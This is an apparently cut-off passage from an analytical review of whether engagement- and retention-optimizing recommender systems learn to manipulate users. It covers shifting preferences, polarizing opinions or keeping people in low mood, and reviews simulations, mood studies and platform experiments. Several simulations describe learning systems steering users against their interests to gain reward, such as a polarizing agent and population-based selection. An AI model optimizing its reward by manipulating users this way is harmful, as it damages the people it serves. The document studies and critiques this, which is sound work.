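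| How the choices are valued | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the user's preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By her preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one and shifted users' preferences towards a single region. Judged by their original preferences, these users' choices had slightly negative value. The myopic policy shifted preferences in the same direction, but less far.

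The penalty adds the second and third rows to the training objective with equal weight. It made the long-horizon policy much better on both measures but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. This is a 30% loss, though the paper describes it as slight, and it leaves the long-horizon policy with less engagement than the ordinary myopic one. At least with these users, a company that adopted the penalty would give up all the engagement it had gained from a longer horizon.

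A similar penalty could apply to mood by counting how long the user would have watched the same feed in the mood she would otherwise have been in. In the two-mood example, with a 98% chance of returning after a gloomy feed, gloomy feeds bring 566.7 discounted minutes from a neutral user and steady feeds bring 504.2. If both comparison moods are neutral, adding the two extra terms gives 1,349 for gloomy feeds and 1,513 for steady ones, so the system would choose steady feeds, which don't change her mood. But the company would have to know how long she would have watched in a mood she was not in.

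Real users' preferences are hidden too, so the researchers also trained a neural network on simulated click histories to infer preferences and predict how they would change under a new policy. For the long-horizon policy without a penalty, the network estimated a total of 8.91 over the three rows, while the true total was 6.33. It still ranked the penalized policy higher, at 14.87. A model like this might therefore help a company decide which of two policies is safer before launching either, but it could underestimate the harm from the worse one.

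The paper states that its setting was chosen as one in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, so the 31% gain can't be used to predict what real users would do.

A penalty can also fail because of how the designer models the user. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, analyse a platform that never recommends harmful items, but whose users may find harmful items elsewhere if they ignore its suggestions. If a user's tastes are fixed, the platform can reduce harm only by making her more likely to click on a suggestion, which the objective already rewards. They prove that in that case ranking by predicted clicks is optimal, however heavily the objective penalizes harm.

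This no longer holds once her choices affect her tastes, because harmless suggestions can gradually change how drawn she is to harmful items. By analogy, a penalty on low mood might do little if the system's model left out the feed's effect on mood.

### Users who can leave

The user-tampering simulation gives every user exactly thirty recommendations, so the recommender loses only a few clicks by annoying one. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis, lets users quit. Each user has a political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the recommender chooses from seven categories of content, from far left to far right. An article close to the user's view pulls her towards it, while one more than 1 away on the scale pushes her away from it. Every article she ignores lowers her satisfaction, and once her satisfaction falls below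 a threshold, she may leave for good.

The thesis uses three deep Q-learning agents to test whether someone could deliberately build a recommender to shift opinions. Each agent's input is the last hundred recommendations and whether the user clicked on each. One agent gets a reward of 1 for any click and −1 if the user leaves. The polarizing agent is rewarded only for clicks on far-left and far-right content, and the depolarizing agent only for clicks on the three middle categories. All the agents then serve the same 1,000 test users.

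| Recommender | Share of recommendations clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for polarizing | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for depolarizing | 51% | 23% |

The hand-written rule tries out different content for 25 recommendations and then repeats the category with the highest click rate. As in the user-tampering study, there is no myopic learner.

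The polarizing agent moved most users to the two extremes. It first showed moderate users content close to their views, which increased their engagement with the platform and made their opinions easier to shift, and then switched to extreme content. Overall, 18% of users left, compared with 15% under the ordinary reward, so a platform that tracked only the overall figure would see little sign that close to half of the users who started in the centre had left.

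The agent that earned a reward for any click changed people's beliefs but did not push them to the extremes. Their beliefs gathered around two moderate positions, nobody ended up on the far right, and the agent seldom recommended extreme content. The user-tampering study had a different outcome, even though opposing views can drive people further apart in both simulations.

One likely reason is that polarization affects clicks differently in the two simulations. In the user-tampering study, polarizing a user raises her chance of clicking. In the thesis, that chance depends mainly on how close an article is to her own belief, so a centrist clicks on centrist articles about as readily as an extremist clicks on extreme ones. Polarizing a centrist would therefore gain the recommender little and might drive her away. The two simulations make similar assumptions about how content changes opinions,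 but the incentive to polarize users depends on their assumptions about how opinions affect use.

### Selection among short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues studied one way that learners can come to influence users even when each learner optimizes only for the next response. They used population-based training, in which several copies of a learner train side by side and the procedure periodically replaces the weakest copies with altered versions of the strongest. In their simulated content recommender, learners trained this way could improve their results by changing their own users.

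In an invented example, a training procedure compares two copies of a recommender after five days. Copy A happens to show items that get fewer clicks at first but make its users more responsive later. It gets 9 clicks per user on the first day and 12 on each of the next four, for a total of 57. Copy B gets 10 clicks per user every day, for a total of 50. A learner that counts only the next click would prefer B's choices on the first day, but the procedure compares five-day totals, so it keeps A and copies it. It does this even though neither copy has planned ahead, and both may have a discount factor of zero.

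This works only if each copy keeps the same users throughout the interval. If the company moved users between copies every night, another copy would get the later clicks that A had given up earlier clicks to gain. Wang and colleagues describe a similar outer loop in YouTube's automated search for reward functions.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* notes that Krueger and colleagues used simpler learners than those in current deep reinforcement learning. It also summarizes two ways a learner can benefit from a shift in its users, which are changing the users it already has and attracting more people who are easy to serve.

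The second route could matter for mood because it can raise the proportion of users in low mood without the feed lowering anyone's mood. Suppose 20% of a platform's users are often in low mood, and 1% of them leave per session, compared with 3% of the others. After thirty sessions, the users who are often in low mood make up about 32% of those who remain. If they also watch more, an outer loop that selects for viewing per remaining user would favour whatever feed produced this mix. If it selected for total viewing, the departures would lower that feed's score.

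### Users who stay longer for better videos

Ie and colleagues built a simulator, RecSim, to test SlateQ before its live trial on YouTube. It assumes that satisfying content makes people stay. Each user has a hidden budget of 200 units of time, and the session ends when the budget runs out. Watching a video uses 4 units, minus a bonus that grows with the video's quality, so better videos make sessions longer.

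Under this formula, quality strongly affects how many videos a user watches. A video with a quality of 2 uses about 1.9 units, so a user who watched only such videos would watch about 106. She would watch 50 videos at a quality of 0 and about 33 at −2, where the bonus is negative.

Users can't see a video's quality before they watch it, so they choose by topic. Fourteen of the twenty topics have mostly poor videos, and the other six have mostly good ones. Watching a video shifts a user's interest in its topic, usually reinforcing an interest she already has. At each step the recommender shows three of ten candidate videos. It can show her topics she already likes, or give up some immediate clicks to interest her in better topics.

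The researchers trained myopic and long-horizon systems on the same users and evaluated each on 5,000 of them. Random recommendations averaged a return of 159.2 per session, compared with 166.3 for the myopic system and 174.6 for the best long-horizon version, about 5% more than the myopic one. Average quality rose from −0.543 to −0.306 but stayed below zero because most topics are poor and users choose by interest.

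The better version of SARSA, the one-step method that Ie and colleagues later used in the live test, reached 172.1. This was about 70% of the way from myopic ranking to the best result, although the best result also used a more exact way of assembling the three videos. At least in this simulator, a longer horizon can make a noticeable difference even if the platform doesn't get near the full optimum.

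The long-horizon system earned more reward partly by changing users' interests, as did the systems in the user-tampering and preference-shift studies. In this study the change looks like an improvement because the researchers assumed that quality both satisfies users and lengthens their sessions. If they had reversed the sign of the bonus, so that poor videos used up less time than good ones, the same algorithm would have been rewarded for steering users towards poor topics.

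Mood could be added to the same budget rule by assuming that either good or low mood makes each video use less time. The best policy would then tend to promote whichever mood had that effect, by cheering users up or keeping them low. Reinforcement learning could find either strategy, so running the simulation would not show which assumption was true. The simulator also covers only a single session, so it cannot show whether users who stay longer take more or less time to return.

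### Simulated emotions

In the studies above, the hidden state is a preference, an interest or an opinion. Research on emotion in recommender systems often aims instead to detect how someone feels and suggest something suitable, such as relaxing music after a stressful day. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) reviews 207 papers in this area and explains that systems which respond to mood infer it from a person's behaviour, history on the service, and context. The long-horizon systems at YouTube and Kuaishou already use similar information, but the survey describes moods and emotions as hard to detect reliably in real time.

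*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,000 users over thirty days, with a library of 1,000 videos labelled by emotion. Most of the time, an ordinary model that predicts whether a user will watch a video makes the recommendations. After three or more days of negative or neutral emotion, a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0.95 takes over. Its reward combines engagement, a bonus when the user moves out of a negative state, and a bonus for changes in behaviour that the researchers' analysis linked to better emotions.

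Jain and colleagues report that this cut the average number of negative days from 5.22 with the ordinary model alone to 2.14, while engagement fell by only 2.25%. If the same held for real people, a platform could relieve low mood while losing very little engagement, but there are good reasons to doubt the figures.

The paper also tests what each part of the reward contributes. In this second set of results, the full system has 14.98 negative days instead of 2.14, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Removing the emotional part of the reward raises the number only to 15.45. It also slightly shortens average recovery time, from 7.82 days to 7.74, although the text describes it as longer. Removing the engagement part leaves three of the four reported measures unchanged, including engagement itself. The fourth, a score for how positive users' emotions were, falls from −0.006 to −0.029.

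The measure of emotion is also a problem. Jain and colleagues grouped the simulated days by patterns of use and gave each group an emotional label. Frequent interaction and steady viewing counted as "happy", passive use as "disappointed", and a lot of scrolling with little watching as "stressed". Their model predicted these labels with 98.3% accuracy, but the labels came from the same kind of usage data as its inputs. The high accuracy shows that the model learned the labelling scheme, but doesn't show that it could recognize how a person felt.

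The labels would also count a user as happy if she watched and commented steadily while miserable, so a recommender that increased this kind of use would appear to improve her mood.

Emotion also does not affect how long these users watch or whether they leave. The simulator draws daily viewing time from a range that depends on the type of user, and increases it at weekends and on random busy days. The chance of leaving depends on the type of user and on recent changes in engagement. Because a simulated user watches for just as long whether the system has labelled her happy or stressed, a policy could not increase viewing time by keeping her in a low mood.

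## Studies of whether low mood lengthens use or drives people away

The two-mood example assumes that people in low mood watch for longer than people who feel neutral, and the incentive depends on that assumption. Low mood could lengthen or shorten a person's current session, bring her back sooner or later, or make her more or less likely to leave the app for good. How much each effect matters depends on whether the objective counts minutes or returning time.

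Many studies of mood and use measure total minutes in an hour, a day or a week, which combines session length with the number of visits. Suppose a woman normally opens an app ten times a day for six minutes each time. On a day when her mood is low, she opens it eight times for seven and a half minutes each. The total is an hour on both days, so a study of daily minutes would find no effect of mood, even though her sessions are 25% longer and further apart.

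The results can also depend on whether researchers compare different people or the same person at different times. Depressed people might use their phones more than others because of their age, work or sleep, even if a single bad evening has no effect on anyone's use. In *Smartphone use in a large US adult population*, Winbush, McDuff and colleagues (2025) found that people who used non-social apps more than others tended to report worse moods. But in weeks when a person used those apps more than usual, their mood tended to be slightly better.

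The within-person results are the relevant ones for a passing low mood. Much of the research on TikTok instead compares different people, and its results are mixed. *Scrolling through adolescence*, a systematic review, includes one study in which more time on TikTok was associated with more depressive symptoms and another in which time on TikTok was unrelated to loneliness or anger.

### Four accounts of what low mood does

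The theory of mood management is that people choose media, often without much thought, to improve a bad mood or prolong a good one. If so, someone in low mood looks for content that helps and abandons content that doesn't. In *United States adults' social media use and digital emotion regulation* (2025), 179 adults surveyed five times a day for two weeks reported a goal of changing their emotions almost 40% of the time. It is less clear whether media use improves people's moods. *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood* is evidence that it does, while Simply Psychology's *Large-Scale Study Reveals Why Your Phone Cannot Fix Your Bad Mood* summarizes an experience-sampling study, *Tapping Into Feelings* (de Segovia Vicente, Van Gaeveren and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that it doesn't.

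Mood-congruent choice is the opposite tendency, a preference for material that matches one's current mood. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, cite research in which people with depression tended to engage with things that kept them sad. They compare this to rumination, in which repeated negative thoughts sustain a low mood. This account concerns what people choose, not how much they watch, but it suggests that a gloomy feed would hold the attention of a user in a low mood better than a cheerful feed would, as in the two-mood example.

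A third possibility is escape from boredom, loneliness or stress. *Caught in the Daily Scroll* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called compensatory internet use, in which people go online to escape problems or cope with negative feelings. The content matters less here, because almost anything absorbing can provide the escape.

People who are depressed often lose interest in things they used to enjoy and do less of them. If this withdrawal extends to apps, low mood should reduce use. However, scrolling takes so little effort that people might continue it after they have stopped seeing friends, and one bad evening may not cause the withdrawal typical of depression.

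| Account | Present session | Next visit | Leaving for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood management | Longer while the feed helps, shorter if it doesn't | Sooner if the last visit helped | More likely if the app keeps failing to help |
| Mood-congruent choice | Longer on a gloomy feed than on a cheerful one | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Escape | Longer | Sooner | Less likely while the app distracts |
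| Withdrawal | Shorter | Later | More likely |

Only the escape explanation predicts that low mood raises use in all three ways. If people use a system to manage their moods, it would usually gain by helping them feel better, because users return to what works. The exception is when brief relief followed by relapse brings people back more often than lasting relief would. Yang and colleagues suggest such a cycle, in which short videos ease anxiety for a while and people then feel worse.

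### Use in the hours and days after a low mood

In experience-sampling studies, researchers prompt people to report how they feel, often several times a day, while software or the people themselves record their phone use. Researchers can then check whether a person uses the phone more than usual after feeling worse than usual. Elmer, Fernández and colleagues (2025) checked this for mood and loneliness in *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults*. Yang and colleagues studied anxiety and short videos, and Winbush and colleagues, who included researchers at Google, studied mood and all phone use. *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being* covers a younger group.

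The table gives within-person results as standardized coefficients. A coefficient of 0.05 would mean that feeling one standard deviation worse precedes a rise in use of 0.05 standard deviations.

| Study | People | Feeling | When use was measured | Use after feeling worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elmer and colleagues | 225 in Spain, 30 in the Netherlands | Mood, loneliness | The next hour, from phone logs | More after loneliness; all links between 0.00 and 0.08 |
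| Yang and colleagues | 389 Chinese students | Anxiety | The next of two daily surveys, self-reported | Viewing time −0.007 (95% interval −0.020 to 0.006) |
| Winbush and colleagues | 10,099 US adults | Mood | The next week, from phone logs | Social apps −0.005 (p = 0.30), other apps −0.012 (p = 0.03) |
| *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being* | 82 adolescents, average age 13 | Well-being | Later use over 45 days, from phone logs | Shorter use |

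None of these studies clearly showed that low mood leads to longer use. The two clearest results on general mood or well-being, for American adults' use of non-social apps and for the adolescents, point towards less use when people feel worse. That fits withdrawal better than escape, although the effect is tiny among the adults and close to zero for many of the adolescents.

Elmer and colleagues found that when people felt lonelier than usual, though not when their mood was low, they used their phones more over the next hour, especially for social media. An earlier version of the paper, *The Feedback Loop Between Smartphone Usage and Momentary Well-Being*, reports links with phone use of 0.00 to 0.04 for mood and 0.04 to 0.09 for loneliness, whether the feeling or the phone use came first. PsyPost's *New study uncovers a vicious cycle* (2023) likewise reports that feeling less connected preceded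 more phone use, but lower well-being did not precede longer screen time. An incentive to keep users lonely therefore has somewhat better support than an incentive to keep them in low mood, though the effect is small and some of the extra use may be messages to friends.

Winbush and colleagues have by far the largest sample. Their participants averaged 62 minutes a day on social apps, with a standard deviation of about 67 minutes. On that scale, a mood one standard deviation worse than usual preceded about 20 seconds less social-app use per day in the following week. The 95% interval runs from roughly a minute less to 20 seconds more, an increase of about 0.5%.

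The data are evidence against a large average effect, such as the 20% longer sessions that low mood causes on the steady feed in the two-mood example. A psychologist could reasonably call this no effect, but the data can't rule out an effect big enough to interest a platform. The live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou mostly reported gains of well under 1%, and the companies counted them as successes.

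The timing of the measurements limits the result more seriously. At 8 a.m., participants answered one question about how they had felt over the last day, and the main analysis relates a week's average answer to use in the following week. A low mood that lifted overnight would barely show up. Winbush and colleagues found a similar within-person pattern when they compared each day with the next, but that comparison still leaves out what someone did on the evening they felt low. Their "social" category follows the labels in Google's app store, so apps listed under video or music count as non-social.

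Yang and colleagues surveyed students about their short-video viewing around midday and late in the evening for 30 days. Anxiety at one survey didn't predict how long students had watched by the next. When students reported watching more than usual, they also reported very slightly less anxiety than usual in the same survey (a correlation of −0.05). Students chose from five ranges of viewing time, the highest being more than two hours, so a rise from two and a half hours to four would not have shown up. Anxiety also involves more agitation than sadness or flatness and might affect use differently. Yang and colleagues suggest that daily changes in viewing may reflect habit rather than coping.

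Averages can also hide groups that respond in opposite ways. Suppose low mood adds ten minutes a day for one user in ten and takes away about a minute for everyone else. The average effect is close to zero, but a policy that could identify the one in ten would increase use by keeping those users low. Winbush and colleagues cite an earlier study that suggests such differences may exist. In it, depressive symptoms predicted more frequent social media use later on, but only among adolescent girls. That study relied on self-reported use, which often differs from phone logs.

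### The length of a single session

Studying single sessions requires a mood report just before each session and a record of when it ends. *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood* came close to this. Participants received texts at various times asking whether they were already on their phones, for how long, and what their mood had been before they started. But a text is more likely to interrupt a long session than a short one, the session hasn't ended when participants answer, and they may misremember their earlier mood once it has changed.

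Session lengths also vary so much that small effects are hard to detect. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), which combined phone logs with questions about regret, found that social media sessions had a median length of 1.4 minutes, a mean of 6.1, a maximum of 149 and a standard deviation of 13.4. A study would need about 1,900 sessions in each mood to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in mean length at the 5% significance level, and about 760,000 in each to detect a 1% difference. Both figures assume independent sessions, which is optimistic when many come from the same person. A university could run the smaller study, but the larger one would probably need a platform's cooperation.

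In the same study, session length correlated only weakly with regret (0.20), which suggests that a long session is weak evidence of unhappiness. Regret correlated more strongly with the feeling of having stayed longer than intended (0.48). Logs record how long a session lasted but not what the person meant to do.

### Viewing logs that users donate

European privacy law lets people request the data a platform holds about them, and some researchers ask users to donate their copies. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) combined donated TikTok histories with survey answers. It grouped people by a TikTok addiction score rather than by mood. Addiction questionnaires typically ask about loss of control over use, so some association with heavy viewing is built into the score. The study also compared different people rather than the same person on good and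 bad days.

TikTok's data export covers the last 180 days and lists each video's address and the time viewing started, but not when it ended. Researchers therefore treat the gap until the next video as the viewing time. For the last video of a session, that gap includes the whole time away from the app, so researchers have to choose a cut-off between a long view and a break. The cut-off they choose affects the measured session lengths.

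These logs are better suited to measuring how soon people return, because they record when each session begins. If participants also reported their mood every evening, researchers could check whether people come back sooner or later after an evening of low mood. Departures would be harder to study this way, because users who deleted their accounts may have no history left to donate, and people who lost interest long ago have little reason to take part.

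### Web browsing and mood

Kelly and Sharot ran four studies, with 1,145 participants in total, on what people choose to look at when they feel low. In the first two, participants browsed the web and shared their browsing histories, and the researchers used a dictionary of emotional words to score how negative each page's text was. One group of 287 browsed for 20 minutes a day for five days, and another of 447 browsed once for 30 minutes.

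People who reported a better mood beforehand then visited pages that were less negative, with standardized coefficients of −0.082 in the first study and −0.097 in the second. People who visited more negative pages also felt worse afterwards, even after accounting for their earlier mood. The second study has only one session per person, so it compares different people. The first combines that comparison with changes in each person's mood over the five days.

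To test causation, Kelly and Sharot randomly assigned 102 people to read two very negative pages or two neutral ones. The negative pages lowered mood, with a coefficient of −0.503, and accounted for about 15% of the variation that age, gender and earlier mood left unexplained. The group averages in the paper show the opposite, which looks like a reporting error because the coefficient and the written description both indicate a drop. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. Those who had read the negative pages chose more negative pages, with an average negativity score of 0.034 against 0.026, a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations.

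Kelly and Sharot conclude that low mood and negative content reinforce each other. The claim that negative content lowers mood is well supported, because people randomly assigned to read negative pages ended up in a worse mood. The claim that low mood leads people to choose negative content is less secure, because the pages changed people's thoughts as well as their feelings. Someone who has just read about a murder might look up the trial out of curiosity. Researchers could separate the two explanations by lowering mood with something unrelated, such as music, and then comparing what people choose to read.

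In the last part of the research, the researchers put labels beside search results showing whether each page tended to make people feel better or worse. People who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages than people who didn't. In a follow-up in which all 200 participants saw labels, they chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24%. This fits mood management and suggests that people sometimes choose negative material because they don't foresee its effect. They have even less chance to foresee it when a feed plays the next video automatically.

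The researchers fixed the browsing time in all of these studies, so the results don't show whether low mood makes people browse for longer, return sooner or give up. The results do lend some support to the assumption in the two-mood example that users in low mood respond more to gloomy material. In that example, this stronger response was enough for myopic ranking to keep them in low mood. Kelly and Sharot similarly note that algorithms trained on past behaviour might prolong a user's state.

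The first condition is that a feed changes mood, and the size of that effect depends on whether researchers vary the content or the amount of use. Kelly and Sharot's two negative pages had a clear short-term effect. By contrast, Winbush and colleagues calculate that for a typical participant's mood to fall by one point on a five-point scale, she would have to add 70 minutes of non-social app use to every hour, which is impossible. Kelly, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms*, recorded the phone screens of 145 adults for up to a year. They found that when the content was one unit more negative than usual for a person, that person's later depression score was 0.36 points higher on a 60-point scale. This result is observational, and it varied so much from person to person that, under the model's assumptions,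 about two people in five would show the opposite pattern.

### Return, departure and the value of p

Studies of how much people use their phones don't directly show whether they return to a particular app. Winbush and colleagues counted phone unlocks, with a median of 41 a day, but someone may unlock a phone to check the time or answer a message. They also recorded apps by category to protect privacy, so their data would look much the same if a participant gave up one social app for another, even though a company training on retention would have lost a user.

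People in low mood may also stop answering surveys, particularly if they are withdrawing from other activities. The analysis would then leave out their use on those days or rely on estimates from the days they did answer, which could make withdrawal look rarer than it is.

Studies of how people feel while using an app give only indirect evidence about whether low mood makes them leave. Tuck, Jackson and Thompson, in *College student depressive symptoms linked to feeling worse*, had 382 students use social media in four ways for three minutes each. Students with more depressive symptoms tended to feel worse during use. The experiment doesn't show whether these students later cut down, leave or continue as before. They should eventually cut down or leave if mood management is the main influence, but they might continue despite feeling worse if escape or habit is stronger.

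In the two-mood example, lowering a neutral user's mood pays only if p, the chance that she returns after a gloomy feed, is above about 0.971. That figure assumes that low users watch a third longer than neutral ones. The evidence on total use makes so large a difference doubtful as an average, and a smaller one raises the break-even point:

| Minutes a low user watches the gloomy feed | Break-even value of p |
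|---|---|
| 40 (33% above the neutral user's 30) | 0.971 |
| 31.5 (5% above) | 0.987 |
| 30.3 (1% above) | 0.9898 |
| 30.15 (0.5% above) | 0.9901 |

In the last row, p has to exceed 0.99, the return rate for the steady feed, so lowering users' mood would be worthwhile only if the gloomy feed lost fewer users than the steady one.

Of these quantities, researchers have measured only total use over a day or a week well enough to narrow the range. The studies described here leave the effect of mood on single sessions uncertain and don't estimate its effect on how soon users return or whether they leave permanently, so p can't be estimated from them. A randomized comparison would need about 2,300 sessions with each feed to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% loss of users per session from a 2% loss. The researchers would also have to wait long enough to know which users had left for good.

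## Long-run experiments on whether retention tracks what users value

The best defence of retention as a goal is that users can leave. If people open an app less often, or delete it, when it wastes their time or makes them feel worse, then optimising for retention over a longer period should reduce clickbait and excessive notifications, and perhaps also discourage feeds that keep people miserable. Several platforms have run experiments long enough to test this for ads, notifications and low-quality content, but there is much less public evidence on mood.

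### Fewer ads and fewer notifications

Google's search-ads team wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore them. This learning is hard to detect in an ordinary A/B test, because people who see more ads also click on more of them straight away. To separate the two effects, the team kept the same browsers in the treatment group, typically for about three months, and then showed the treatment and control groups identical pages (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned.

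That design produces no result until the treatment ends, so the team added another group that saw the new ad settings but was made up of different browsers each day. On any given day both groups saw the same kind of page, but only one had been seeing it for a long time. If the long-exposed group clicked on 2.85% of ads and the other group clicked on 3% (invented figures), long exposure would have reduced people's willingness to click by 5%.

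In tests of ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business.

This is strong evidence that a short test can favour the wrong policy. However, the team measured clicks on ads, and someone who has learned to ignore ads may search as often as before. The experiment's design would be more useful than its result for studying mood. A platform could show two groups different feeds for three months, then give both the same feed and check whether one group still felt worse or watched for longer.

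Notifications are closer to retention because their purpose is to bring people back. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry practice, describes Facebook's test of sending fewer notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. At Instagram, Meta (2022) stopped choosing notifications by their predicted click rate and instead estimated how much difference each one would make, since someone about to open the app anyway may well click on a notification that gains the company nothing. The new method substantially cut the number sent with no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that penalizes repetitive notifications. This system also reduced the daily volume, and it raised the click rate.

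*Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes Twitter's test of reinforcement learning for deciding whether to send notifications. The best version sent fewer notifications than the existing method, people opened a larger share of them, and the number of daily active users rose. But daily active users also rose slightly when Twitter removed the filter and raised the limit on how many notifications it could send, so a team that looked only at that metric could have defended either policy. In the group with the higher limit, the open rate fell and the number of people Twitter could still reach by notification seemed to decline, although the latter change wasn't statistically significant.

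People can easily recognize too many notifications as a nuisance and turn them off. But a user will leave an app because it lowers her mood only if she notices the change and blames the app for it. Kelly and Sharot's experiment with labelled search results suggests that people don't always make that connection.

### Better content and later visits

The review by Cunningham and colleagues includes three cases in which a change to content had different early and later effects. The table also includes Facebook's notification test.

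| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to a goal based on clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| YouTube demotes tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group after three months |
| Facebook removes many quality terms from the ranking formula for a test group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
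| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |

These reversals more likely happened because people gradually lost patience with poor content or came to trust a better feed. Habit alone can't easily explain them, since the group that started ahead should have stayed ahead if use simply led to more use.

The reversals mostly concern content that disappoints people once they open it. In the Facebook test, removing the penalties on clickbait and on sites built to show ads had the biggest effect. A sad video that delivers what its title promises may not disappoint anyone, so the same correction might never apply to it.

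Staff at the workshop behind the review also thought that effortful responses, such as long comments, bookmarks and follows, mattered more for long-term retention than low-effort ones. Pinterest's study of early signs of retention also suggested this. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that these effects are hard to estimate, because observational data mix the effect of a response with differences between people who make it and people who don't.

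Ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent less time and returned less often. In experiments in 2020, such feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These results don't show that people valued the ranked feed more. They don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking either, because the ranked feeds also used quality signals, and the chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content on Facebook by 70%.

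Evidence on how people feel is harder to get. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who received a ranking change meant to promote "meaningful social interactions" with users held out from it for six months, and found no difference in well-being.

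A survey of that size, if split equally, has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. If a change lowered well-being by 0.2 standard deviations among the 5% of users most prone to low mood and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.01, which the survey would probably miss. The result is therefore good evidence against a large average effect, but it provides little evidence about effects on a vulnerable minority.

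An experiment on the social network Bluesky measured enjoyment directly. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that more varied feeds reduced exposure to toxic content over two months, while people enjoyed the platform about as much as before. Effects on individual engagement were modest. A platform may therefore be able to improve what people see without losing users, but two months is short compared with the Facebook tests, and Bluesky's users lean left.

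### Reading value from the timing of returns

Even if retention doesn't equal value, the pattern of a user's returns might contain information about value, and *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to extract it. The method uses psychology's distinction between System 1, which is fast and impulsive, and System 2, which is deliberate and serves a person's longer-term goals. Both can bring a user back to an app. The central assumption is that a session's effect on later returns fades sooner when it works through System 1 than through System 2.

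They model visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The rate of visits at any moment is a base rate plus, for every past session, the amount

α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

where s is the time since that session. Here α₁ is the number of further visits that the session directly triggers on impulse, on average, and α₂ the number it triggers because it was useful. The two β values set how fast these effects fade, and the assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂.

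In their main simulations β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If the unit of time is a day, two invented sessions would produce these average numbers of further visits:

| Session | Within 6 hours | Within 1 day | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly impulsive (α₁ = 0.40, α₂ = 0.10) | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Mostly useful (α₁ = 0.10, α₂ = 0.45) | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The impulsive session does better on next-day returns and the useful one does better in the long run, as defenders of a longer horizon would expect. But if α₁ for the impulsive session rises from 0.40 to 0.50, it eventually triggers 0.60 visits and does better at every horizon. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could maximize daily active users by making sessions so compelling that impulse keeps bringing people back. They propose using the timing of returns to estimate α₂, then ranking by that estimate alone.

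In principle, what a user values can provably be separated from what she finds hard to resist if the data come from the assumed model, the effects of utility and impulse fade at different speeds, and the sessions are varied enough. In simulations, ranking by the recovered utility reached the highest score available. Ranking by a mixture of utility and impulse scored nearly 50% lower once the two conflicted even slightly. When the two effects faded equally fast, the method could no longer separate them.

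Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested the model on real users, and they leave out long-term addiction, in which people may return whatever their last visit was like. Low mood could cause the same problem. If a gloomy feed left someone low for two weeks and she kept returning for distraction, the effect would fade slowly and the method would count it as value. Agarwal and colleagues accept that some users may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet, but they expect returns to be, on average, a better guide than clicks and watch time.

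Kuaishou's RLUR, by contrast, is trained to shorten the time before users return, so it rewards quick returns, which, under this model, come largely from impulse. RLUR also counts later gaps between visits, so its reward would reflect some of the lasting effect of a useful session, but it does not separate that effect from impulse.

### Use that rises while value falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how impulse can keep a user in a session after she has stopped getting value from it. In their basic model, each item is valuable to her up to some point, and later items are worth nothing. After each item, with probability c, she moves on to the next on impulse before she considers leaving. She therefore goes through an average of c/(1 − c) worthless items before she stops.

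Suppose a user is done after ten items on average, each useful item is worth 3 to her, and every item takes time that would be worth 1 to her elsewhere.

| Chance that impulse carries her on | Average items per session | Net value of the session |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 30 − 11 = 19 |
| 95% | 29 | 30 − 29 = 1 |
| 96% | 34 | 30 − 34 = −4 |

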